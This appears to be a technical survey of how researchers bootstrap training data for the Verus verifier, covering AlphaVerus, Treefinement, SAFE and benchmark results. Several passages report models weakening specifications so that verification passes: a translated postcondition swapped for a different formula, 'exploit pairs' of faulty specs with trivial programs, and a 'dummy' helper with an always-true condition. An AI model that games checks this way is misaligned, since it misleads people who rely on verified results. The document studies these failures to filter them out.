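# Bootstrapping training data for Verus and other verification languages with little proof code

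## What Verus checks, and why there is so little proof code to learn from

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification on every input. Verus is a verifier for Rust, a language used for operating systems, storage systems and other software close to the hardware. Rust's compiler already rules out many memory errors, but it does not stop a sorting function from returning an unsorted list. Verus is designed to catch errors of that kind. Language models can write the proofs that Verus needs, but people have published very little Verus code to train them on, so several research groups have set out to generate the training data. The criteria for good data depend on exactly what Verus checks.

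### The parts of a verified program

A verified program consists of a specification, code, and proof annotations. The specification includes a precondition, marked `requires`, that states what a function may assume about its inputs, and a postcondition, marked `ensures`, that states what must be true when the function returns. The code is ordinary Rust. Proof annotations are lines that a developer writes only to help the verifier. Verus deletes everything except the code before compilation, so the proof adds no run-time overhead.

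A small function in the Verus guide shows how specifications work. It multiplies a signed 8-bit integer by eight through three doublings. That type only holds values from −128 to 127, so Verus rejects the function until a precondition limits the input to the range from −16 to 15. Verus then also rejects any caller that passes 20. If a caller passes 10 and asserts that the result is 80, Verus rejects the assertion, although it is true, until the function has a postcondition stating that it returns eight times its input. This is because Verus checks each function separately, and when it checks a caller, it uses only the called function's specification, not its body.

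*VeruSteer* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of checking in Verus. Verus first checks types and its own language rules, and it does not attempt a proof if the program fails there. It then translates everything that has to hold (each postcondition, each precondition at a call, the absence of arithmetic overflow) into logical formulas and sends them to Z3. Z3 is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which tries to decide automatically whether a formula about integers, arrays and the like can be true. To show that known facts A imply a claim B, Verus uses the solver to check whether A and not-B can be true together. If they cannot, B follows. If they can, or if the solver stops without an answer, Verus reports an error. The code may still be correct when this happens, because the solver may need more hints, which are given as proof annotations.

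### A binary search, clause by clause

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution*, introduce a data-making system with the name SAFE, and they explain Verus with a function that finds a number k in a sorted vector v. Without the Rust syntax, and with other variable names, it looks like this:

```
search(v, k) returns r
    requires    v is in ascending order
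                k occurs somewhere in v
    ensures     r is a valid position in v
                v[r] = k

    lo := 0
    hi := length(v) - 1
    while lo ≠ hi
        invariant   hi < length(v)
                    k occurs somewhere in v[lo..hi]
                    v is in ascending order
        mid := lo + (hi - lo) / 2
        if v[mid] < k  then  lo := mid + 1
                       else  hi := mid
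    return lo
```

The preconditions require that the vector is sorted and that it contains k, so the function needs no way to report "not found". Requiring k to be in the vector also rules out an empty vector, for which the subtraction that sets `hi` would take an unsigned integer below zero. The postconditions require that the result is a valid index and that k is at that index. If k occurs several times, the function may return any of its positions.

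A loop may run any number of times, so the solver cannot follow it to the end. Verus instead requires loop invariants, properties that hold before and after every pass, and checks them by induction. An invariant must hold when the loop starts, and each pass must preserve it. After the loop, Verus must be able to prove what comes next from the invariants and the fact that the loop condition is false.

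The invariant `hi < length(v)` ensures that every access is inside the vector and that r is a valid position when the loop ends. The invariant about ascending order repeats the precondition because Verus treats a loop as a separate function, which inherits nothing from the function around it. This keeps the solver's formulas small. According to the guide's chapter *Loops and invariants*, developers can turn this isolation off, but larger functions then take longer to verify.

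The proof depends on the middle invariant, that k lies between `lo` and `hi`. When the loop ends, `lo` equals `hi`, so k must be at the one position left. To see that each pass preserves the invariant, let w be k's position before the pass. If v[mid] is less than k, the code moves `lo` to mid + 1. Ascending order would give k ≤ v[mid] if w were at or before mid, so w must be at least mid + 1 and is still in the range. If v[mid] is at least k, the code moves `hi` down to mid. If w is at or before mid, it is still in the range. If w is after mid, ascending order means v[mid] must equal k, so mid can serve as the position instead.

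Nobody has to write that argument down. Z3 finds it by taking the statement about ascending order, which covers all pairs of positions, and plugging in the positions that already appear in the problem. The guide's binary search example traces these substitutions, then shows how easily they can go wrong. If the developer instead defined ascending order as "each element is no greater than its neighbour", the definition would be mathematically equivalent, but each substitution would produce a new neighbour to substitute, and Verus would stop with a resource-limit error. Equivalent specifications can therefore need very different amounts of proof.

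Chen and colleagues also print the error messages that appear when the middle invariant is deleted. Verus reports that it cannot establish v[r] = k, since nothing connects the loop to k any more. It also reports a possible arithmetic underflow or overflow, twice, on the line that computes `mid`. These errors have the same cause. The deleted invariant guaranteed that k occurs somewhere between `lo` and `hi`, which implies that `lo` is not greater than `hi`. Without it, Verus cannot rule out that `hi - lo` is negative. If the other two invariants are deleted as well, Verus cannot verify the access to v[mid] either. One missing line can produce several errors in places where nothing is wrong, which is part of why proofs are hard for a model to repair.

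The 2024 listing would fail today under default settings. Verus now requires loops to have a `decreases` clause, an expression that shrinks with every pass and so shows that the loop stops (see the guide's chapter *Lightweight termination checking*). The guide's current version of the listing uses the distance between the two indices. Even a small change like this can make stored proofs out of date.

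### All or nothing

Lean, a proof assistant, checks a proof step by step, so a search program can keep a promising first step and try different second steps. Verus gives the solver a whole function, with the annotations as hints. Chen and colleagues conclude that the search methods developed for Lean do not carry over to Verus, because there is no natural way to divide a Verus proof into steps and no clear way to tell whether an annotation in a failed proof was useful. A model has to write a complete proof and, if it fails, repair the whole thing.

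This is true of the final verdict but slightly too pessimistic about the feedback before it, because Verus also reports how many obligations it proved and where the errors are. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) uses such counts to rank failed attempts. But a higher count does not always mean that an attempt is closer to a finished proof. Jiang and colleagues recorded alternative repairs of a program that sums the numbers from 1 to n. At one point, fixing a possible overflow gave a version with six proved obligations, while fixing an assertion gave a version with five. Only the version with five led to a finished proof within the budget.

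### Two tasks for a model

Aggarwal and colleagues represent the verifier as a function that takes a specification, an implementation and a proof, and returns 1 or 0. This notation makes it easy to separate two tasks that researchers often report side by side. In proof completion, the model receives the specification and the code and supplies the annotations; for the binary search, it would receive everything except the three invariants. In verified code generation, the model receives only the specification and must write both the loop and the invariants.

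SAFE is for proof completion. Aggarwal and colleagues regard that task as artificial because it assumes someone else has already written correct code, and they aim at verified code generation instead. Their objection matters if the goal is a model that writes new software, but much less if a team wants to verify an operating-system kernel it already has. A success rate on one task is weak evidence about performance on the other, so comparisons should treat the two separately.

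Verus does not check whether the specification is right in either task. It treats the `requires` and `ensures` clauses as the definition of what the developer wants. If a model wrote a specification weaker than anyone would want, Verus will still accept the program.

### How much verified Rust exists

There are millions of Rust code examples, but few include Verus proofs. In 2024, Aggarwal and colleagues counted fewer than 10 public Verus repositories, and Chen and colleagues put the number of verified Rust files on GitHub at fewer than 500. By 2026 the supply had grown but was still small. In the VeruSyn paper, *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026), Di, Chen and colleagues report eight open verified systems with under 200,000 lines in total, from which other researchers had extracted under 1,000 stand-alone proof tasks. They do not expect the total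 to pass one million lines in the next couple of years, and they think that is too little to train a language model.

*SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent count, made in November 2026, of 230,300 lines of Rust and 2,693 proof functions in six open Verus projects. This is more than the figure for eight systems, mostly because the selection differs. Five of the six projects are among those eight and account for about 136,000 lines. The remaining 94,600 belong to TLA-RS, which the earlier collection did not include. The Verus team's list of publications also links to code for verified systems outside the eight, including VeriSMo, a security module for confidential virtual machines, and CortenMM, a memory manager. The published totals are therefore rough and somewhat low, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor for ordinary training to be an option.

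Little Verus proof code exists, partly because Verus was only about three years old in 2024 and partly because proofs take a lot of labour to write. *Verus* (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of verified systems with 6,100 lines of implementation and 31,000 lines of proof, or about five lines of proof for each line of implementation. According to Chen and colleagues, even experts needed many months to write a couple of thousand lines of proof, and the collections of Lean proofs that others have trained models on took more than a decade to build.

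Dafny, an older language with verification built in, has more proof code to learn from than Verus, but still not much. *Formal Disco* (Poesia, Henniger and colleagues, 2026) identifies DafnyBench as the largest public Dafny collection, with fewer than 800 files. Aggarwal and colleagues, who translate from it, report 562 programs.

Some models can already write Verus proofs without new data. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) tested several commercial models on 849 proof tasks from real systems. Claude Opus 4.5, running in a general coding agent, proved 94% of them, while the smaller o4-mini proved 17%. Di and colleagues suspect that the strongest models rely on knowledge of Rust and of verification in general that small models lack. But Opus 4.5 cost $13.65 per task on average, so the main reason to manufacture data is to train models that are cheap, or that anyone can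 download and run.

### Learning from what the verifier accepts

There are two common ways to make a model learn from examples. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on pairs of input and desired output. For proof completion the input S is a function with its specification, and the output y is the same function with working annotations. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ so as to lower the loss

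−Σᵢ log P_θ(yᵢ | S, y₍<ᵢ₎),

in other words, so as to make each token (a word or piece of a word) of the accepted proof more probable, given S and the tokens before it. Few-shot prompting leaves the parameters alone and puts a handful of worked examples into the model's instructions. It works with very little data, but only a limited number of examples fit, and every query has to carry them again.

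Neither method supplies its own examples. Most of the systems for Verus get them from some form of expert iteration, which Chen and colleagues adopted from earlier work on mathematical proofs in Lean. The model makes many attempts at each problem in a pool, and the verifier checks them, so no human has to label anything. The accepted attempts join the training set, and a new model, fine-tuned on the larger set, attempts the pool again. AlphaVerus runs a similar loop without fine-tuning, and instead uses the accepted programs as examples in the next round's prompt.

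Even a poor model can start such a loop. If it proves a certain function in 1% of its attempts, the probability of at least one proof in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Training on that proof should raise the rate and help the model prove functions that were slightly too hard before. But a model that proves nothing has no proofs to train on, so the loop needs a seed set, a small collection of examples good enough to produce some first successes. Aggarwal and colleagues call this the bootstrapping problem. The loop is also limited by its pool of programs. SAFE draws on about 21,000 Rust programs, and as Di and colleagues point out, no number of rounds will verify more programs than the pool contains. The model also learns only from the problems it solves, and easy ones are likely to dominate the early rounds.

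### Benchmarks, and the meaning of pass@k

DafnyBench supplies programs for translation and is also used to test models that write Dafny. MBPP and HumanEval are collections of short programming exercises with ordinary test cases, and researchers have rewritten parts of both with formal specifications. When Chen and colleagues first used VerusBench, it had 139 tasks, of which 78 came from the Dafny version of MBPP, 38 from a software verification contest and 23 from Verus tutorials. It has since grown to 150 tasks. SAFE also takes training programs from MBPP, though from a different split, and evaluators need to watch for this kind of overlap in any test. HumanEval-Verus consists of HumanEval exercises rewritten in Verus with formal specifications. VeruSAGE-Bench consists of 849 tasks that Yang and colleagues extracted from eight verified systems. Each task is a file containing one function,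 with its proof removed, and everything the function depends on.

Yang and colleagues compared the Verus benchmarks by average size per task. Their count includes helper lemmas, which are separately proved facts that the main proof can use.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Lines of specification | Lines of proof | Of these, loop invariants | Helper lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerusBench | 150 | 8 | 11 | 7 | 0.07 |
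| HumanEval-Verus | 74 | 25 | 29 | 7 | 0.96 |
| VeruSAGE-Bench | 849 | 498 | 54 | 1 | 2.6 |

The binary search would fit in VerusBench, where loop invariants make up most of the proof. In systems code they make up less than 2%, because there are few loops. Proofs of systems code depend instead on lemmas and on reading hundreds of lines of specification. A good score on the small benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can write invariants, may therefore not predict how well it can verify a kernel.

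Papers usually report results as pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is accepted; Chen and colleagues call it Accuracy@K. In ordinary code generation, a high pass@10 can be of little use because the user may not know which of the ten programs is right. A verifier lets the user identify the right one, so pass@k measures how often a user can get a usable program from k attempts.

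To estimate it for one task, draw n attempts, with n at least k, and count the number c that pass. Then imagine picking k of the n at random. The chance that all k come from the n − c failures is C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. So

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Take a task on which 10 of 100 attempts pass. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 90/100, or 10%. For k = 10 it gives 1 − C(90, 10)/C(100, 10), which is about 67%. The shortcut 1 − 0.9¹⁰ gives 65%, a little low, because it treats the ten attempts as if the same one could come up twice. When n equals k the estimate is simply 1 if anything passed and 0 otherwise, and that is how Chen and colleagues score their model.

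"Accuracy@K" may cover a different number of attempts in different papers, so readers need to check what K counts. When Chen and colleagues let their model repair its own failures, "Accuracy@100" means 10 first attempts and then 10 repairs of each, so up to 110 proofs in all. For K = 1 they take the model's single most probable output, and for K = 10 they sample at random.

### The order of work

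Chen and colleagues describe a shortage of programs, specifications and proofs. Suitable programs are scarce because Verus does not support all of Rust and many small programs have nothing worth proving. Those that exist have no formal specifications, without which there is nothing to prove. Making data therefore means getting programs, then specifications, then proofs, discarding results that pass for bad reasons, training on the rest, and testing the model on problems it has not seen. The methods differ most in where they start in this sequence. Some start from verified programs that already have code, specifications and proofs, but in Dafny rather than Verus. Others start from ordinary Rust programs, which have only the code, or have a model invent programs from scratch.

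## Translating verified Dafny programs into Verus

Translating a verified Dafny program could supply a specification, code and proof annotations for Verus. Microsoft Research created Dafny and an Amazon team now supports it, according to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026). Developers have written Dafny programs for over a decade, including case studies and solutions to verification contests, which *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) mentions. Dafny and Verus use the same keywords for preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants, and both rely on the Z3 solver.

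A compiler would translate Dafny into Verus more dependably than a language model, but nobody has a suitable one. *Formal Verification of a Token Sale Launchpad* (2025) describes Dafny proofs about blockchain software that runs in Rust, and reports that no production-ready, trusted tool generates Rust from Dafny. Even a good compiler would solve only part of the problem, because ordinary compilers drop the specifications and proof annotations, which are the scarce parts.

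### What does not carry over

Executable Dafny code can use integers of any size and mathematical sequences. Verus allows these only in specifications and proofs, and its executable code has to use Rust's own types, such as `u32` (whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295) and `Vec` (a vector in memory). A translator therefore has to choose a type for every variable and add conversions wherever a specification refers to a value in the executable code. Dafny also manages memory automatically, while Rust's ownership rules restrict which part of a program may use or change a value, so the translator has to decide whether a function borrows a vector or takes ownership of it.

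Rust's limited integers also create new things to prove. One of the Dafny programs that Aggarwal and colleagues translated computes a sequence T with T(0) = 0. To get T(k), it takes the previous value and subtracts k if that value is greater than k, and otherwise adds k. The sequence begins 0, 1, 3, 6, 2, 7, 1, 8, 16. Here is the function in simplified notation, with the two lines that a faithful Verus version would have to add:

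```
compute(n) returns t
    requires    2n ≤ 4,294,967,295           <- only in Verus
    ensures     t = T(n)

    t := 0
    k := 0
    while k < n
        invariant   k ≤ n
                    t = T(k)
                    2n ≤ 4,294,967,295       <- only in Verus
        k := k + 1
        if t > k  then  t := t - k
                  else  t := t + k
    return t
```

In Dafny all three variables are natural numbers with no upper limit, so nothing can overflow. In Verus they might have the type `u32`, and Verus then checks that each arithmetic operation in the loop stays in range. Adding 1 to k is safe because k is less than n, which fits in the type. The subtraction is safe because it only happens when t is greater than k. The addition t + k only happens when t is at most k, so the sum is at most 2k, and so at most 2n. The new precondition keeps the sum below the limit. Verus requires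 it again as a loop invariant, like the precondition in the binary search, whereas Dafny retains facts about variables that the loop does not change. T can stay a function on unbounded numbers because it occurs only in the specification.

The Verus version proves less than the Dafny original, because it covers natural numbers only up to 2,147,483,647 rather than all of them. That restriction is reasonable, but a translator could also remove the overflow error by requiring n ≤ 10, and Verus would accept that too. Aggarwal and colleagues address this by instructing their model to add a precondition only in response to an overflow error and to choose a generous bound. Their example of an unreasonable bound is a limit of ten on the length of an array.

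### Sampling 256 translations

AlphaVerus uses one open-weights model, Llama 3.1 70B, for the whole process. In the first stage, exploration, the model receives a file that explains Verus syntax, five example programs from the Verus repository, and a Dafny program to translate. Its instructions allow it to change data types but not the specification or the invariants. It then writes 256 candidate translations, sampled with enough randomness that they differ.

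Verus checks all the candidate translations. If any verify, they go on to filters that look for cheating proofs and weak specifications. If none verifies, AlphaVerus keeps only the syntactically correct candidates and tries to repair them. Ordinary expert iteration would discard these too, which could mean losing almost everything useful in a language the model can barely write.

### Repairing whole programs in a tree

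The repair stage is a tree search called Treefinement. Each node is a complete program together with the error messages that Verus returned for it. To expand a node, the model reads the program, the messages and a few examples of earlier repairs, then writes several new versions of the whole program, which become the node's children. The search ends when a version verifies or the tree is eight levels deep.

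Aggarwal and colleagues work with complete programs because the cause of an error can be far from the line that Verus reports, as with the missing invariant in the binary search. A tree search that can only append the next line, like those used to find mathematical solutions, could not go back and add the invariant.

The search needs some way to tell promising failures from hopeless ones. AlphaVerus gives each program y the score

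s(y) = (verified functions − α × errors − β × warnings) / (verified functions + unverified functions),

with α = 0.1 and β = 0.03. A program with two verified functions, one unverified function and one error scores (2 − 0.1)/3 = 0.63. A warning would lower this by 0.01. Verifying the third function and thereby removing the error would raise it to 1. The formula therefore mostly measures the share of functions that verify, and errors and warnings serve to separate programs with equal shares. Aggarwal and colleagues did not tune the two constants.

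The score is easy to compute because it needs only Verus's output and no trained scoring model, but it is coarse. In the paper's example, Verus reports a broken invariant and a possible overflow in the same function, and these count as one error. The count seems to come from Verus's summary line. If so, a repair that fixes the invariant but leaves the overflow does not improve the score. Every failed version of a single-function program would then score the same, apart from differences in warnings, and the score would give the search almost no guidance.

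### How REBASE divides the budget

Treefinement could use any tree search. Aggarwal and colleagues chose REBASE (reward balanced search), which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, had designed for mathematics problems. Suppose the search has a budget of B new nodes for the next level. REBASE gives the node j, with score R_j, this many children:

W_j = Round( B × exp(R_j / T) / Σₖ exp(R_k / T) ).

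The fraction is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1. The temperature T controls how unequal the shares are. At a very high temperature, all nodes get the same number of children, and at a very low temperature, the best node gets nearly all of them.

AlphaVerus uses a budget of 32 per level and a temperature of 0.1. The following table applies these settings to three invented candidates with three functions each, and compares the results with those at a temperature of 1.

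| Candidate | Verified | Errors | Warnings | Score | Children at T = 0.1 | Children at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.633 | 17 | 12 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.623 | 15 | 12 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.267 | 0 | 8 |

At 0.1, the search drops candidate C and splits its effort almost evenly between the other two. Aggarwal and colleagues say they sample nodes according to these shares instead of rounding, so C would occasionally get a child, but on average fewer than one in 32. This is efficient if higher-scoring programs are better starting points, but risky when a lower-scoring program is the better one, as in the summing program that Jiang and colleagues studied.

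In REBASE's original setting, each node added one step to a mathematical solution, and a trained reward model scored it. Wu and colleagues tested this on 500 competition problems with Llemma 7B, a small model for mathematics. REBASE got 46.8% right with 32 solutions per problem, while sampling 256 independent solutions got 45.5% right and used almost seven times as much computation. Both methods chose the final answer by a weighted vote. AlphaVerus needs no vote, because a single verified program ends the search. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) still divides the budget by score, as REBASE does, but reduces the total budget at points where the model shows little uncertainty.

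### Accepted programs return as examples

AlphaVerus adds each translation that passes Verus and the filters, paired with its Dafny source, to its pool of examples. In the next round, it prompts the model with a random selection from this pool instead of only the original five. Successful repairs go into a second pool. AlphaVerus pairs every failed version on the path to a verified program with that final program, so a path with three failures gives three repair examples. The loop then repeats on the same Dafny programs. The model's weights never change, which avoids the expense of fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model and lets other models use the same examples.

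The number of translated programs rose with every round. Aggarwal and colleagues read the translations and found that the first successes involved basic syntax, followed by simple number theory and later by mutable arrays and sets. They also used the examples from each round for verified code generation on HumanEval-Verus. The share of tasks solved within 32 attempts kept rising, but the share solved within 256 attempts levelled off. This suggests that the later examples mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve with enough attempts, and helped it solve few new ones.

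### What the translation produced

Aggarwal and colleagues started with the 782 programs in DafnyBench and removed those that Dafny can verify without proof annotations, since these contain no proof to learn from. That left 562. One round of exploration over these programs can generate up to about 144,000 candidate translations. The team ended up with 247 accepted programs (44% of the 562), 102 error trajectories (the paths from a failed program to a verified one), and 579 exploit pairs, each made up of a faulty specification and a trivial program that satisfies it. They published these as the Dafny2Verus collection.

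Some of the translations are substantial. One source program describes two simple state machines and proves that each step of one corresponds to a step of the other. The model moved the machines from separate Dafny modules into a single file, gave them different names, and wrote out the case analysis that the proof needs. This program needed no size limits because it consists entirely of definitions and proofs, which can use unbounded integers. The model added two preconditions to another program, a pair of search functions. The first ensures that positions fit in a 32-bit integer, which the code requires. The second unnecessarily limits the search to ranges of fewer than 100,000 elements.

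A third printed example, the translation of the function for the sequence T, is wrong. The model replaced the postcondition t = T(n) with t = n(n + 1)/2, and wrote a loop that only counts up to n, followed by a line that evaluates the formula. Verus accepts this because the code satisfies the new specification. The two definitions agree for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which may be how the mistake arose, but at n = 4 the Dafny function returns 2 and the Verus function returns 10. The filters were supposed to catch such changes, so 247 is the number of accepted programs, at least one of which is not a faithful translation.

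The harm from such an error depends on how the example is used later. The example is still a valid, if clumsy, instance of verified code generation, because its specification, code and proof agree with each other. But it is wrong as a translation, and the next round may include it in the prompt for translating other Dafny programs.

### Tree search against plain repair

Aggarwal and colleagues compared several ways of repairing failed programs, using the collection as examples and testing on verified code generation. The HumanEval set has 85 functions, which they obtained by splitting up 49 programs, and the MBPP set has 78 programs. They allowed each repair method 256 repairs, either in one round or in eight rounds of 32. The scores are pass@256 for Llama 3.1 70B.

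| Method | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary few-shot prompt, without the collection | 11.8% | 26.9% |
| Exploration with the collection | 27.1% | 59.1% |
| Exploration, then one round of repair | 29.4% | 61.5% |
| Exploration, then eight rounds of linear repair | 29.4% | 62.8% |
| Exploration, then best-first search | 28.2% | 61.5% |
| Exploration, then Treefinement with REBASE | 32.9% | 65.7% |

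Treefinement performed best on both benchmarks, and Aggarwal and colleagues found that sampling more first attempts did not produce the same gain. But its margin over linear repair, in which each program has only one successor, is small. On HumanEval, Treefinement solved 28 functions and linear repair solved 25, and some of these functions come from the same original program. On MBPP, the margin is about two programs. The collection of translated examples made a much larger difference, raising the number of functions solved from 10 to 23 before any repair. The evidence that translated examples help is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence for Treefinement's search.

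AlphaVerus (Aggarwal et al., ICML 2025) used a model from 2024. Current models are far stronger and may respond differently to repair. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) tested repair on 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. For the same number of generations, the open model GPT-OSS-120B did no better with chains of repairs than with independent attempts, and chains of 15 repairs often did worse. Gemini 3 Flash kept improving over 15 rounds of repair, and its success rate in Dafny nearly tripled. The value of repair therefore depends heavily on the model. These results do not contradict those of AlphaVerus, because *AlgoVeri* used plain chains, without AlphaVerus's scores or its examples of earlier repairs.

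### Translating only the specification

Most of AlphaVerus's effort goes into making proofs work in the new language. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) skipped that step in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* because they needed only specifications for their tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean. "Vericoding" is their word for verified code generation. A model translates a specification, and the target language's tool checks that it compiles with a placeholder in place of the code. If it doesn't, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to a set number of times. A second model then compares the result with the source.

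Translating verified Dafny programs into Verus is much easier. The 443 usable Dafny tasks made from DafnyBench, each with one function to write, produced 440 tasks in Verus and 440 in Lean. The yield was lower for programming-contest problems from the APPS collection, where 536 of 677 tasks were translated successfully from Dafny to Verus.

Quality was a bigger problem than quantity. Of the 440 Verus tasks from DafnyBench, 150 had what Bursuc and colleagues call ghost-type issues, where types for specifications are confused with types for running code. The other Verus sets had 27 such files in total. The team also read five solved tasks for each language and source, and found that roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. These percentages are approximate because the sample was small, but all the tasks in it had already passed the automatic checks.

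A translation can compile and still be meaningless. In one example, a Dafny specification used helper functions, such as one that splits text into lines, without defining them. The model had to supply definitions in Verus, so it wrote a function that always returns the word "dummy" and made the condition for valid input always true. A person would have noticed that the source was incomplete, but the translation hid this.

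Bad translation may also explain part of the difference in success rates between the languages. Bursuc and colleagues ran nine models on the tasks and counted a task as solved if any of them solved it. For the DafnyBench tasks, the success rate was 72% in Dafny and 35% in Verus. For tasks that people originally wrote in Verus, the gap was smaller, with 96% in Dafny and 78% in Verus. The two sets also differ in difficulty, so this is only weak evidence.

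Zhao and colleagues compared Dafny, Verus and Lean without using translation. Experts in formal methods wrote the specifications for all 77 algorithms by hand and made sure they had the same meaning in each language. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40% in Dafny, 25% in Verus and 8% in Lean, so Verus is harder for models than Dafny even when the specification is right. Their error analysis suggests that syntax is a major reason. In Dafny, the model fixed its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and could then work on the proof. In Verus, such errors continued through all 15 rounds, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the need to follow Rust's rules and Verus's rules together. A translator wastes attempts on these errors, because Verus cannot check the proof in a candidate that does not parse. The finding also supports AlphaVerus's decision to put a syntax file in the first prompt.

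### A limit on the number of programs

Translation cannot produce more distinct programs than it starts with. AlphaVerus could write several versions of the same function, but further rounds can only bring the number of distinct programs closer to 562. A larger source would help, but Dafny code is also scarce. *Re:Form* (2025), which trains models to write Dafny, searched public repositories and existing datasets and had only about 1,200 samples left after cleaning. At AlphaVerus's success rate, these would give roughly 530 Verus programs. SAFE's pool of ordinary Rust programs is far larger.

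*Re:Form* addressed the shortage by using a model to convert Python programs into Dafny, which brought its dataset to 20,000 functions. AlphaVerus could in principle translate those too, but each program would then have gone through two machine translations, and any mistake in the first would carry over into the second. The Dafny step adds no human-written specification or proof here, so adding specifications and proofs directly to Rust code would be simpler.

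The translations also offer few examples of the problems that occur in systems code, because their source, DafnyBench, is mostly short algorithms, and Dafny programs have no Rust ownership to reason about. They may be most useful as a seed set. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses the Dafny2Verus collection this way, to start a loop in which a model writes up to 32,000 new problems per round.

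## Adding specifications and proofs to ordinary Rust programs

Ordinary Rust programs are plentiful, but they come without specifications or proofs, so a system that makes training data from them has to write both. SAFE starts from 45,395 short functions, about 80 times as many programs as AlphaVerus had available to translate. The functions come from two public collections of programming exercises, MBPP and CodeNet. Chen and colleagues extracted Rust solutions from CodeNet and translated the MBPP solutions from Python. Each exercise has an English description and, on average, three test cases (inputs with known correct outputs).

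SAFE then works in three steps. It uses GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and DeepSeekCoder-33B, an open-weights coding model with 33 billion parameters, to write the specifications and proofs.

| Step | Writer | What SAFE keeps | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect functions | People | Single functions | 45,395 |
| Convert them for Verus | GPT-4o | Functions that pass Verus's syntax check | 21,398 |
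| Write specifications | GPT-4o, then DeepSeekCoder | Specifications that fit the test cases well enough | 19,017 |
| Write proofs | GPT-4o, then DeepSeekCoder | Programs that Verus verifies | 9,706 |

SAFE ended up with about 21 verified programs for every 100 functions it started with. The 19,017 in the third step are specifications, not functions. SAFE keeps up to three specifications per function, so these specifications could belong to as few as 6,339 functions.

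### Converting the code and describing it

Verus did not fully support some common Rust features, including `for` loops, iterators and hash maps. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of unsupported features from the Verus documentation and asked it to replace them, for example by turning an iterator into a `while` loop. SAFE did this once per function and discarded the 53% of functions that Verus still could not parse.

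The syntax check does not detect whether GPT-4o changed what a function does. Such changes do less harm here than in translation from Dafny, because SAFE checks the specification against the test cases and Verus then checks the code against the specification. If GPT-4o broke a function, a specification of the original behaviour has no valid proof, so the function is excluded. A broken function can still be kept if its specification is weak, but its code, specification and proof are then consistent, so it is still a valid example of proof completion.

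In the second step, a model reads a function and its English description and writes preconditions and postconditions. GPT-4o wrote the first set. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeekCoder on it and used the new model to write specifications for all 21,398 functions. The first round produced 102,549 specifications, of which SAFE kept 16,530. A second round produced 117,759, of which it kept 19,017. SAFE keeps a specification if it accepts most of the known correct outputs and rejects most of the deliberately altered ones. The specification does not need to be perfect, because it is meant to give the next model something to prove.

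### The cold start

DeepSeekCoder had barely seen Verus, so Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to make the seed set. A simple prompt did not work, because GPT-4o rarely wrote all the necessary loop invariants without adding a wrong one. The team replaced it with a long prompt that gives a procedure for writing invariants:

- For every variable that a loop reads, state its initial value, and for every variable that it changes, state its current value.
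- Copy any fixed bounds from the precondition into every loop.
- State the length of every array that the loop uses.
- If the loop never changes an array, make the invariants about that array cover all of its elements.
- If the first pass through the loop is a special case, add a version of the invariant that applies only to later passes.

Much of this advice deals with the way Verus isolates loops.

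Even with this prompt, GPT-4o needed 20 to 30 samples per program on average. After running continuously for a month, it had proved fewer than 20% of the programs. The paper's main text reports "more than one thousand" proved functions, while the appendix reports 3,673. The appendix figure fits the rest of the paper better, since 3,673 is 17% of the converted functions and 1,000 would be under 5%.

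According to the appendix, the second step also started from the specifications of these 3,673 functions. DeepSeekCoder therefore first learned to write specifications from ones that GPT-4o had been able to prove, which may have biased the whole dataset towards easy properties. After the seed set was complete, SAFE used DeepSeekCoder to write all further proofs.

### Three rounds of proofs

Chen and colleagues ran three rounds of expert iteration with DeepSeekCoder. The models from rounds 2 and 3 were also trained on failed proofs paired with working ones. The results below are for the 139-task version of VerusBench and count only proofs that worked on the first try, without repair.

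| Model | Verified programs available for training | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the long prompt | none | 25.9% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeekCoder, round 1 | 3,673 | 32.4% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeekCoder, round 2 | 8,368 | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder, round 3 | 9,706 | 43.2% | 54.0% |

The round 1 DeepSeekCoder model already did better on its first attempt than GPT-4o, which had written all its training proofs. This was possible because Verus had filtered out GPT-4o's failed proofs, so DeepSeekCoder learned only from the successful ones.

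Results on the three parts of VerusBench developed very differently. Each cell in the next table gives the number of tasks solved at the first attempt, followed by the number solved within ten attempts.

| Part of VerusBench | GPT-4o, long prompt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification contest (38 tasks) | 15 / 23 | 21 / 31 | 28 / 34 | 30 / 35 |
| MBPP (78 tasks) | 15 / 26 | 23 / 24 | 23 / 24 | 24 / 28 |
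| Verus tutorials (23 tasks) | 6 / 8 | 1 / 3 | 8 / 11 | 6 / 12 |

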